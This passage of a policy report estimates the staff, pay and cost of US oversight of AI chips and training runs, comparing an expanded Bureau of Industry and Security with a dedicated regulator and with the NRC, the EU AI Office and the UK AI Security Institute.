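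The gap will probably grow in January 2027. The President has decided to freeze general federal pay and give law enforcement staff another 3.8 percent, according to OPM's *2027 Special Rates for Certain Law Enforcement Personnel* (2026). The cap will stay at $197,200. These pay rules favor the investigators BIS wants to hire in large numbers and make it harder to attract the technical experts who support them.

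### Pay at leading AI companies

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI commonly advertised research engineering jobs with base salaries between about $300,000 and $500,000, and some went higher. The bottom of that range is about 2.5 times the lowest GS-13 salary in Washington, and the top is about 2.5 times the federal pay cap. The companies' salaries have probably risen since then, so these ratios may now be higher.

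Stock awards widen the gap much further. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, which is 7.6 times the federal cap before salary. A few large awards can raise an average, and employees of a private company cannot always sell their shares. But even a tenth of that amount, added to a $400,000 salary, would bring the total to $550,000, or 2.8 times the cap.

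These companies compete for a small group of people, so BIS doesn't need to outbid them for everyone it hires. Fortune (2026) reported that unemployment among recent college graduates reached 5.6 percent at the end of 2025. OPM has been trying to recruit young workers. A graduate with a machine-learning degree might find $122,000 attractive, but someone who has never trained a large model may not notice that a week is missing from a developer's log.

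### Legal ways around the cap

| Method | Effect | Whether BIS can use it now |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-hire authority | Speeds up selection but leaves pay unchanged | Yes, and it does |
| Special rates | Raise pay, but only to $197,200 | Agents have them; engineers would need OPM's approval |
| Recruitment incentive | Usually adds up to 25 percent of salary a year for up to four years | Yes, if it has the money |
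| Critical-position pay | Raises salary to about $253,000 | Yes, with OPM's approval |
| Temporary appointment | Brings in a specialist for a few years, normally under the same cap | Yes |
| Exchange with a university, nonprofit or national laboratory | Lets the home employer keep paying the specialist | Yes |
| Exchange with an AI company | Would let company staff work at BIS on company pay | No, it would need a statute |
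| Separate pay scale | Frees the agency from the General Schedule | No, it would need a statute |

Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for veterans. The Bureau of Industry and Security used it for the senior investigator's post in April 2026 and has also used it to recruit a special agent in charge. In 2023 the Office of Personnel Management allowed every agency to use direct hire for several kinds of AI job. Direct hire shortens selection but not the security clearance, which accounts for most of the wait before an agent's first day.

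A recruitment incentive is the simplest way to raise an engineer's pay. A 25 percent incentive on a salary of $197,200 brings total pay to $246,500. Critical-position pay is slightly higher and continues as long as the post remains approved. It is meant for posts that require exceptional expertise and are crucial to an agency's mission. OPM decides whether to approve a post after consulting the White House budget office, and the law allows only 800 such posts across the government. BIS could make a good case for a chief machine-learning specialist, but probably not for a whole team.

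Agencies can borrow staff more easily from universities than from companies. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a professor, or a scientist at a national laboratory, work at an agency for up to two years at a time while staying on their employer's payroll. Private companies do not qualify, and a criminal law generally bars them from supplementing a federal employee's salary. A company can still give an engineer leave to take a temporary government job at government pay. OPM's Tech Force program, announced in December 2025, recruits technologists for about two years with the help of technology companies.

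Congress has gone further for financial regulators, letting several of them, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, set their own pay scales and pay some staff well above the General Schedule cap. Roughly a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000, when its salaries lagged behind those of other financial regulators. Congress gave the SEC a separate scale in 2002, and departures fell. The end of the dot-com boom had also reduced the number of private jobs, so higher pay explains only part of the drop.

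If BIS had a separate pay scale for a few specialists and paid ten of them $400,000 each instead of $197,200, salaries would rise by about $2 million a year, or less than 1 percent of the bureau's 2026 budget. Setting up the scale could take years. Congress authorized special pay for cybersecurity staff at the Department of Homeland Security in 2014, and the department did not launch the system until 2021.

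### What the UK AI Security Institute offers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attracts technical staff while paying less than companies do. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs with total pay between £65,000 and £145,000. At $1.30 to the pound, the top figure is about $189,000, slightly less than the US federal pay cap.

The institute has nevertheless built a technical staff of more than 100. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. These hires are strong evidence that some experts will take a large pay cut to work for a government.

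But the institute did not recruit them on normal civil service pay. At its most senior advertised level, the base salary was about £69,000, and a special allowance for technical talent could add £76,000. Salaries are also generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so a British recruit may give up less by joining the government. BIS can already pay as much as the institute, but American engineers would give up more to join the bureau.

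### Workforce cuts and weaker job protection

Government jobs used to offer security in return for lower pay, but that offer became less convincing in 2025. The Commerce Department's workforce shrank by 14.7 percent between December 2024 and January 2026, as 10,591 people left and the department hired 3,698, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The federal hiring freeze now has no end date, although agencies can exempt national security posts, which should cover much of the bureau's work.

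In 2025 the Commerce Department lost 28.1 percent of its probationary employees and 21.0 percent of its staff overall, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026). Probation usually lasts one or two years after hiring or after promotion to a management job. NOAA, the department's weather and ocean agency, accounts for much of the gap between the two rates. Without NOAA, they were about 24.5 percent and 20.4 percent.

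If BIS hired 290 agents and lost 24.5 percent of them in a year, 219 would remain. Its actual losses could be much lower, because the administration favors law enforcement hiring. But with any losses, BIS would have to recruit more than 290 agents to end the year with 290, and its experienced agents would have to train the replacements too.

Managers can now dismiss probationary staff for reasons other than poor performance or conduct, including the needs of the agency. Under an April 2025 executive order, new employees lose their jobs at the end of probation unless the agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest. Agency heads can exempt national security posts. In August 2026, according to Legis1, OPM issued a final rule limiting appeals, effective September 2. OPM's earlier proposal would have allowed appeals only over partisan or marital-status discrimination or certain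 procedural failures.

Of the probationary employees who left the 11 agencies GAO examined, 78.6 percent left voluntarily, by resigning or retiring, and 17.8 percent were dismissed or laid off. The voluntary departures include people who accepted a government offer to resign with several months' pay, and some may have feared losing their jobs anyway. An engineer considering a job at BIS would have to weigh the risk of losing it, as well as the company job and unvested stock they would give up to take it.

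### Company stock and the move to industry

The law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. A general exemption covers up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares of the companies involved in a matter, but not shares in private companies. The law does not require engineers to sell their shares if they stay out of matters affecting the company.

Keeping employees off work that affects their investments is practical at an agency that oversees hundreds of companies, but it works badly for overseeing training runs, because a rule or decision about one leading developer often affects the value of its competitors. A recruit with $2 million in one developer's shares might have to avoid so much work that BIS would have little reason to hire them. Selling the shares solves the problem, and the government can let the recruit postpone capital gains tax on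 a required sale. But holders of private shares may have to wait until the company permits a sale.

Some regulators have stricter rules on stock ownership. The SEC bars its staff from owning shares in companies it directly regulates, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission bans many employees from holding nuclear companies' stock. A similar ban on AI and chip stocks would be easy to understand and would prevent arguments over individual cases. It would also deter some of the people best able to do the work, unless the agency gave them time to sell their shares.

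The rules for leaving are looser. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they worked on, such as a license or an investigation, but they can join that company and advise its staff privately. An engineer who has read a developer's training logs could therefore join that developer the following month.

Congress set a tougher rule for some senior bank examiners, who must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they oversaw. A similar rule for AI oversight staff would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer. But AI changes quickly, and many engineers would refuse a job that kept them out of the industry for a year afterward. Paying them during that year would make the rule more acceptable, at a cost of about $2 million for ten departing specialists at the pay cap.

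### Whether mission matters more than pay

Supporters of government AI institutes often argue that experts will accept lower pay for important work and access to unreleased models. Neither the UK institute nor its American counterpart could match company pay, but the UK institute's recruits are evidence for this view, as is Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined the American institute in 2024.

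Two departures suggest that good staff may not stay in government long. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic, whose models the institute had arranged to test. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy at the White House, also went to Anthropic. Both left government around a change of administration, so pay may not have been a major reason.

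The 2025 workforce figures are broader evidence that pay only partly explains staff losses. The Department of Homeland Security lost staff equal to 12.1 percent of its workforce, while the Department of Education lost 70.4 percent. Both pay many employees on the General Schedule. The administration was expanding immigration enforcement and trying to close the Education Department, which explains the difference far better than salaries do. BIS also lost experienced licensing staff after a change in leadership, although their pay had not been cut.

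The mission is a weaker reason to accept lower pay at BIS than at an AI institute. The bureau can offer engineers important work on chip controls, but not access to domestic training runs or unreleased models. A researcher who would give up $200,000 a year to study the most advanced models might not do so to classify servers. Authority to examine training runs could therefore help BIS with recruitment as well as oversight, though salary would still matter to engineers with families and San Francisco mortgages.

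## Estimating the staff and cost of a dedicated compute regulator

A dedicated compute regulator would be an agency whose main duty is to oversee AI chips, data centers and training runs. Its size would depend on which of those jobs Congress gave it and how much of the checking it did itself. An estimate starts with the work:

*Staff for a task = cases a year × hours per case ÷ 1,600*

*Annual cost = (staff for all tasks + management, legal, security and computing staff) × cost per position*

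A full-time federal job covers 2,080 hours a year. Holidays, leave, training and meetings leave about 1,600 for casework.

### What one position costs

The cost per position is the budget for a group of positions divided by their number. It covers pay, benefits, travel, equipment and overhead. For 2027 the administration wants $179 million more for 370 new enforcement positions and $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, according to Kessler. That is about $484,000 for each enforcement position and $308,000 for each engineer or technical expert. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* gives similar rates for the year before.

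| Group of posts | Budget | Posts | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| New enforcement posts, 2026 request | $106 million | 226 | $469,000 |
| New engineers, 2026 request | $6 million | 19 | $316,000 |
| New enforcement posts, 2027 request | $179 million | 370 | $484,000 |
| New engineers and technical experts, 2027 request | $11.7 million | 38 | $308,000 |
| All enforcement posts, 2024 | $86 million | 247 | $348,000 |
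| All of BIS, 2024 | $191 million | 585 | $326,000 |

A new enforcement post costs 39 percent more than the 2024 average for existing ones. Some of the difference is probably one-time spending on vehicles, equipment and training, so the cost could fall after the first year. In addition, 40 of the new posts are overseas, where staff cost more. But new staff don't all start on the first day, and BIS expected its 226 enforcement recruits to provide 176 years of work in 2026, at a cost of about $602,000 for each year worked. For a new regulator, the engineers' rate of about $310,000 is a reasonable low estimate, and the agents' rate of about $480,000 is a reasonable high one.

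*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an office to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities, budgets $400,000 for each of 15 staff. With technology, training and outreach, the office would cost $8 million a year, or $533,000 per person. A small office spreads its fixed costs over fewer people, so the per-person figure would probably be too high for an agency of several hundred.

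### Training-run oversight with about 100 staff

The three designs below are illustrations with assumed caseloads. In the smallest, 12 developers each train two models a year that are large enough to need oversight. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to meet the thresholds in its 2024 reporting proposal, so 12 is toward the top of that range.

| Work for one developer | Cases a year | Hours per case | Total hours |
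|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| Large training runs | 2 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Inspections of security and safeguards | 2 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Incidents and follow-up questions | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Total | | | 6,400, or 4 examiners |

Overseeing 12 developers would take 48 examiners. The agency would also need 15 measurement specialists to develop its tests and methods, 12 lawyers and rule writers, 15 security and computing staff to protect the companies' secrets, and 10 managers, for a total of 100 people.

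*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), which compares auditing in nine industries, offers a check on the number of examiners. It estimates how many people each part of an AI audit would need if the risks proved critical. Judging the evidence on one model's governance, data, capabilities and cybersecurity would take one person 4.5 to 24 months. For 24 models a year, that is 9 to 48 full-time examiners. Forty-eight examiners could do this work even at the high estimate, but they would have no time left for quarterly reports or inspections.

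Collecting the evidence takes much longer. The same estimates include four kinds of demanding test for each model, such as having weapons experts probe it for dangerous knowledge, and each kind takes 10 to 100 people for a month. All the tasks together take roughly 54 to 457 person-months per model. The 100-person agency is therefore realistic only if developers or outside auditors run most of the tests and the agency repeats a few.

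The balance between examiners and lawyers looks plausible. A table in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* compares staff who monitor companies with staff who are lawyers at federal regulators. Monitors make up 93 percent of the two groups at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and 53 percent at the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the 100-person design, examiners and measurement specialists would make up 84 percent.

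### Adding chips, data centers and smuggling cases

A registry of AI chips in the United States would show the regulator where large clusters are and help it notice chips that leave the country. Suppose the registry covers 10 million chips and 0.1 percent raise an alert each month. If each server has eight chips that all fail together, the agency would have 15,000 alerts a year, counting one per server. It would also inspect 400 domestic data centers twice a year, sending four people for a week each time. This work would require about 200 more staff, for a total of 300.

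The largest design adds overseas checks and criminal investigators. It assumes 800 small smuggling cases and 40 large ones a year, plus 600 data center checks abroad, at the earlier rate of 15 checks per officer.

| Added work | Cases a year | Hours per case | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry alerts | 15,000 | 4 | 38 |
| Domestic data center inspections | 800 | 160 | 80 |
| Registry engineers, lawyers, security, computing and management | | | 82 |
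| Total added to reach 300 | | | 200 |
| Small smuggling cases | 800 | 180 | 90 |
| Large smuggling cases | 40 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Data center checks abroad | 600 | 107 | 40 |
| Analysts, engineers, lawyers, security, computing and management | | | 170 |
| Total added to reach 700 | | | 400 |

The largest design would have 190 agents for AI chips alone, while BIS had about 150 for all goods in mid-2025. The design also assumes far more chip cases than prosecutors have made public, so it is closer to an upper estimate than a recommendation.

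| Design | Staff | Cost at $310,000 each | Cost at $480,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 100 | $31 million | $48 million |
| Plus a chip registry and domestic inspections | 300 | $93 million | $144 million |
| Plus overseas checks and investigators | 700 | $217 million | $336 million |

Most of the staff in the first two designs are more like engineers than armed agents, so the lower rate is the better starting point. The third design would cost about $256 million if the agency paid the higher rate for its 230 agents and overseas officers and the lower rate for everyone else.

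These totals leave out the cost of the computing power needed to check developers' claims. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, repeating one hour of training on 100,000 chips costs $200,000. Five such checks on each of 24 runs a year would cost $24 million, at least half the staff budget of the smallest design. Congress could avoid most of that expense by requiring developers to repeat the training on their own machines while examiners watch.

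### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the smallest design, at $310,000 per position.

| Change | Staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $31 million |
| 6 developers instead of 12 | 76 | $24 million |
| 24 developers | 148 | $46 million |
| Twice as many hours for each developer | 148 | $46 million |
| $200,000 more for each of the 63 examiners and measurement specialists | 100 | $44 million |
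| The agency runs every test itself, low estimate | 160 | $50 million |
| The agency runs every test itself, high estimate | 966 | $299 million |

The number of staff needed depends most on how much testing the agency does itself. The high estimate is extreme because it assumes that every test on every model needs the maximum number of people. It also dates from 2024, and better software may have reduced the work since then. But even a fifth of that testing would need about 180 people, more than the entire 100-person agency.

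The salary premium is modest by comparison. Paying every examiner and measurement specialist an extra $200,000 would add $12.6 million a year, slightly less than doubling the number of developers would. Saving that money would not be worthwhile if the agency ended up with staff who could not spot a misleading log. However, Congress would have to exempt the agency from the federal pay cap before it could pay them that much.

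In the largest design, the number of smuggling cases affects the cost more than pay does. If there were only 100 small cases and 10 large ones a year, 36 agents could handle them instead of 190. At BIS's rate for enforcement posts, that would save about $75 million. Congress therefore needs better evidence on smuggling before it can decide how large an investigative force should be, but it could set up a training-run regulator without that evidence.

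The rules would also change the workload. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a regulator that would approve large training runs before they began. A developer would submit its safety and security plans, along with predictions of the model's capabilities at several points during training. After checking these, the regulator would authorize a timetable, an amount of computing power and particular data centers. During the run, it would carry out inspections, compare the model's progress with the predictions, and plan the tests for final approval. In extreme cases it could pause training.

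Approving a run would take longer than reviewing a report. If each run took 3,600 hours of examiner time instead of 1,600, the agency would need 30 more examiners for 24 runs, at a cost of about $9 million a year. Some of them would have to be on call, because thousands of chips could sit idle each day a decision is pending.

### Comparison with existing agencies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the closest American example of a technical safety regulator that also inspects facilities. Its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* gives the agency's 2026 budget as $971.5 million for 2,802 full-time equivalents, or about $347,000 each, which is within the range used for the three designs. Work on operating reactors takes 1,380 full-time equivalents, or 14 to 15 for each of the country's roughly 95 reactors, compared with about eight for each developer in the smallest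 AI design.

A reactor is a poor stand-in for a developer, because one company may own several reactors and each runs for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's administrative staffing is a better guide. Corporate support accounts for 574 of its full-time equivalents, or 20 percent. The smallest design for an AI regulator has 25 percent of its staff in management, security and computing, which seems reasonable for a new agency that must protect extremely valuable model weights.

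The NRC stations resident inspectors, usually two, at nuclear power plants. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that some AI regulators might also work permanently in developers' offices. Placing two examiners at each of 12 developers would occupy half of the 48 examiners. These examiners could learn about a new training run within days instead of waiting for a quarterly report. But people who spend years in the same office may become too trusting, so the agency would have to rotate them, as the NRC does.

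| Agency | Staff | Budget | Main funding source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 2,802 full-time equivalents in 2026 | $971.5 million in 2026 | Industry fees, 84% |
| EU AI Office | More than 140, then 38 more announced in July 2026 | €46.5 million at the start | EU budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | £66 million a year | UK government |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Unclear | Up to $10 million in 2024 for its predecessor | Congress |

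The duties of the European Union's AI Office are closer to those of the smallest design. Since August 2, 2026, the office has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order changes or withdrawal from the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office as badly short of resources for this work.

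The European Commission's AI Office started small and borrowed most of its resources. It needed about 100 people, 20 of them from within the Commission, and the EU's long-term budget contained no additional money for it, Euronews (2024) reported. It later grew to more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Many of the other staff do not regulate developers. The office's six units include one for AI and robotics research and another for socially useful AI, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

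In November 2025 the EU's AI Office planned to hire 53 more people, partly to centralize enforcement (MLex, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). In July 2026 the Commission announced 38 additional staff to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Those 38 may be among the planned 53. If all of them were new and nobody left, the office would have about 180 people.

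Outside proposals for the EU are close to the 100-person design or somewhat above it. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a call for 100 full-time staff in the safety unit and 200 for the whole AI Act. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. These recommendations come from people who want stronger oversight, so they are weaker evidence than an agency's records of hours worked. National authorities also do part of the EU's work, and a draft German law proposed 100 staff for Germany's authority alone.

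The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is well above the $31 million to $48 million estimated for a training-run regulator of similar size. The institute pays for research and grants as well as testing, which probably explains much of the difference. If Congress wanted the regulator to study new dangers and develop safeguards too, $86 million would be a better estimate than $48 million, even before allowing for higher American salaries.

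The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be an obvious starting point for a training-run regulator because it already tests advanced models. Its funding comes from the budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. At $310,000 to $480,000 a position, the full $10 million would pay for 21 to 32 people, less than a third of the staff in the smallest design.

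Another way to check the designs is to scale other regulators' staffing by the size of the industry they oversee. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* did this for a US AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue. AI would have 600 to 900 auditing staff at the aviation regulator's ratio and 100 to 200 at the medical device regulator's. The paper concludes that government bodies would need hundreds of people if they took a large part in AI audits.

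The conclusion is plausible, but as the paper acknowledges, revenue is a poor measure of workload. At $100 billion in revenue, the aviation ratio of about 29 staff per billion dollars would imply about 2,900 staff, even if the same 12 developers still trained 24 models a year. Counting models, sites and investigations gives a more useful estimate.

### What published proposals say about money

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a 15-person office that would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies. If all 15 people worked on the reports, they could spend between 24 and 240 staff hours on each. Twenty-four hours is enough to decide which agency should see a report, but not to confirm whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The proposal bases its budget on the federal cybersecurity agency's existing program for software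 flaws.

Proposals for a larger regulator often focus on how to raise the money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends charging AI companies an evaluation fee based on the number of model families, how much they have changed, and how difficult they are to assess. A fund would collect the fees, and a public body would approve its budget. The proposal is modeled on the public board that inspects American auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves that board's budget.

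Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees for the Food and Drug Administration to review their products. A similar system for AI would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses its own auditor. But companies could still press for faster reviews in return for their fees. Congress could reduce that pressure by setting the fees in law and charging them whether or not a model passed.

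*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a tax on the AI sector could provide steady money for oversight. Its revenue could be steadier than that from fees on individual models, which would fall in a year with few new models. But Congress would have to reserve the money for the regulator, and there would be other demands on it. Senator Mark Kelly, for example, has proposed a fund, financed by technology companies, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures.

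Bills in Congress have tended to give the work to existing departments. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would put a mandatory testing program in the Energy Department. An earlier bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024, would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. Either approach would let the new staff use the department's offices, payroll and secure rooms. If sharing these eliminated the need for half of the 37 lawyers, managers, and security and computing staff in the smallest design, the cost would fall by about $6 million a year.

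### How large the fees would be

Twelve developers could cover the cost of the smallest design with fees of $2.6 million to $4 million each. Nuclear operators have recently paid the NRC about $5 million a year for each reactor. A fee that size would be minor for a leading AI company but could hurt a small developer, which is a good reason to base fees on how much work each company creates for the regulator.

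A chip registry could charge owners instead. The 200 people added for the registry and inspections would cost $62 million to $96 million a year. That is about $6 to $10 per chip each year if spread over 10 million chips, or no more than 0.025 percent of a $40,000 purchase price.

Fees would be a less suitable way to fund smuggling investigations, because smugglers would not pay them and lawful exporters would bear the cost of other people's crimes. ECRA also forbids BIS from charging fees for processing license applications. The Constitution bars taxes on exports, so any charge on exported chips would have to be a genuine fee for a service.

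### The case for a new agency

A dedicated regulator could hire mainly to oversee compute, while BIS must weigh that work against its many other duties. The 2027 budget request includes $20 million more for tariff work, which would pay for about 65 engineers at BIS's rate.

A new agency could also have a legal duty to protect the public from dangerous models, a duty that export law does not give BIS. A clear safety mandate would help it set priorities and recruit researchers.

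Separating the regulator from the Commerce Department might protect some decisions from trade politics. The long pause in Entity List additions came from negotiations with China, and a safety regulator would have less reason to take part in such talks. But the experience of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggests that separation offers limited protection. Its five commissioners serve five-year terms, yet its budget document lists carrying out the administration's agenda, including deregulation, among its priorities. In May 2026, all five commissioners were due before a Senate committee after lawmakers raised concerns about the agency's independence (Portuondo 2026, *NRC members called back to Capitol Hill*).

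A new agency would also start slowly. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that creating one could take years. Once it existed, it would generally have to publish proposed rules and consider public comments before adopting final ones. AI could change in the meantime, so a definition of a large training run might be out of date by the time it took effect. Congress could help by setting the initial thresholds and letting the agency revise them quickly, but companies would have less warning of changes.

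### The case for enlarging BIS

BIS already has investigators who can make arrests, a network of overseas officials, access to intelligence and years of records on suspicious buyers. Most of the 400 people added in the largest design would do work that BIS does now. A new agency would have to recruit them from BIS or build a second force to pursue the same smugglers. Either choice would delay current investigations.

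BIS also has the advantage of existing legal powers, which it can use against smugglers without waiting for a new law. ARI urged Congress to fund the whole 2027 increase, arguing that BIS is one of the most important federal agencies for protecting America's technological lead. That argument is strong for stopping chip smuggling but does little to justify putting BIS in charge of domestic training runs.

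A larger BIS budget would not necessarily increase oversight of AI. From 2013 to 2024 the bureau gained 182 positions, according to GAO, but only one was in the unit that reviews licenses. If Congress enlarged BIS to oversee AI compute, it could set aside money for specified tasks and require the bureau to report the hours spent on them. Otherwise, BIS could reassign the new staff to the next urgent tariff investigation.

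### Dividing the work

Congress could instead have a specialized regulator oversee training runs and leave exports and smuggling to BIS. The regulator would need about 100 people and cost $31 million to $48 million a year, or 17 to 27 percent of the $179 million increase requested for BIS enforcement in 2027. BIS could use its own increase for agents and overseas officers, who would do familiar work.

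This division makes sense because the two jobs require different evidence and skills. The chip registry is harder to assign, because a registered server might run a large training job one month and be shipped to Malaysia the next. BIS is probably better suited to run the registry, since the bureau already issues export licenses and can investigate missing chips. The training-run regulator would need direct access to the entries for domestic data centers.

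Sharing access is the weakest part of this plan, as other departments' trouble with BIS's files suggests. Congress would have to specify who could see what, and how quickly. If each agency assigned ten people to joint cases at $310,000 per person, the extra cost would be about $6 million a year, much less than the cost of building a second investigative force.

Dividing the work has more in its favor than moving it all to a new agency, because it adds the missing specialists without disrupting BIS's investigations. The regulator could be a new agency or an expanded Center for AI Standards and Innovation with legal powers. Expanding the center would be quicker, but developers might stop cooperating with it voluntarily if it had legal powers. This option would also keep the regulator inside the Commerce Department.

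### The same appropriators and the same labor market

Skeptics can object that a new agency would have to ask the same Congress for money and recruit from the same small group of experts as BIS. Congress gave BIS $235 million when the President asked for $303 million, and it might also give a new regulator less than it needed.

Charging fees would partly address the objection. Fees covered $819 million of the NRC's 2026 budget, leaving taxpayers to provide $153 million. If the smallest AI regulator recovered the same share, it would cost taxpayers about $5 million to $8 million a year, which a committee could fund far more easily than $48 million.

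Congress decides how much even a fee-funded agency may spend. For 2027 the administration proposed cutting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget by $79 million, or 8 percent. Fees would fall by $63 million, so industry would receive most of the savings. Fees therefore reduce what the Treasury spends on a regulator, but they don't protect the regulator from a president or Congress that wants less regulation. Congress could also change the law to let BIS charge some fees, so fee funding alone is not a reason to create another agency.

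The labor-market objection has a similar answer, since Congress could exempt BIS specialists from the federal pay cap just as it could exempt a new agency's. Any recruiting advantage for a new agency would have to come from the work and the speed of hiring. The EU AI Office and the UK institute seek some of the same people, and at least two members of the EU office moved to the UK institute in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The British government had freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy, but it had also provided £100 million at the start, more than twice the EU office's €46.5 million, so the institute's structure may explain only part of its appeal.

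The UK institute's 100 technical staff are good evidence that a government can recruit enough people for the smallest design, which needs 63 examiners and measurement specialists. They are much weaker evidence that it can staff an agency that runs every test itself, which might need several hundred. A new American regulator could recruit from BIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national laboratories. If half of its 63 specialists came from those places, the government would gain only about 32, unless those organizations replaced the people they lost.
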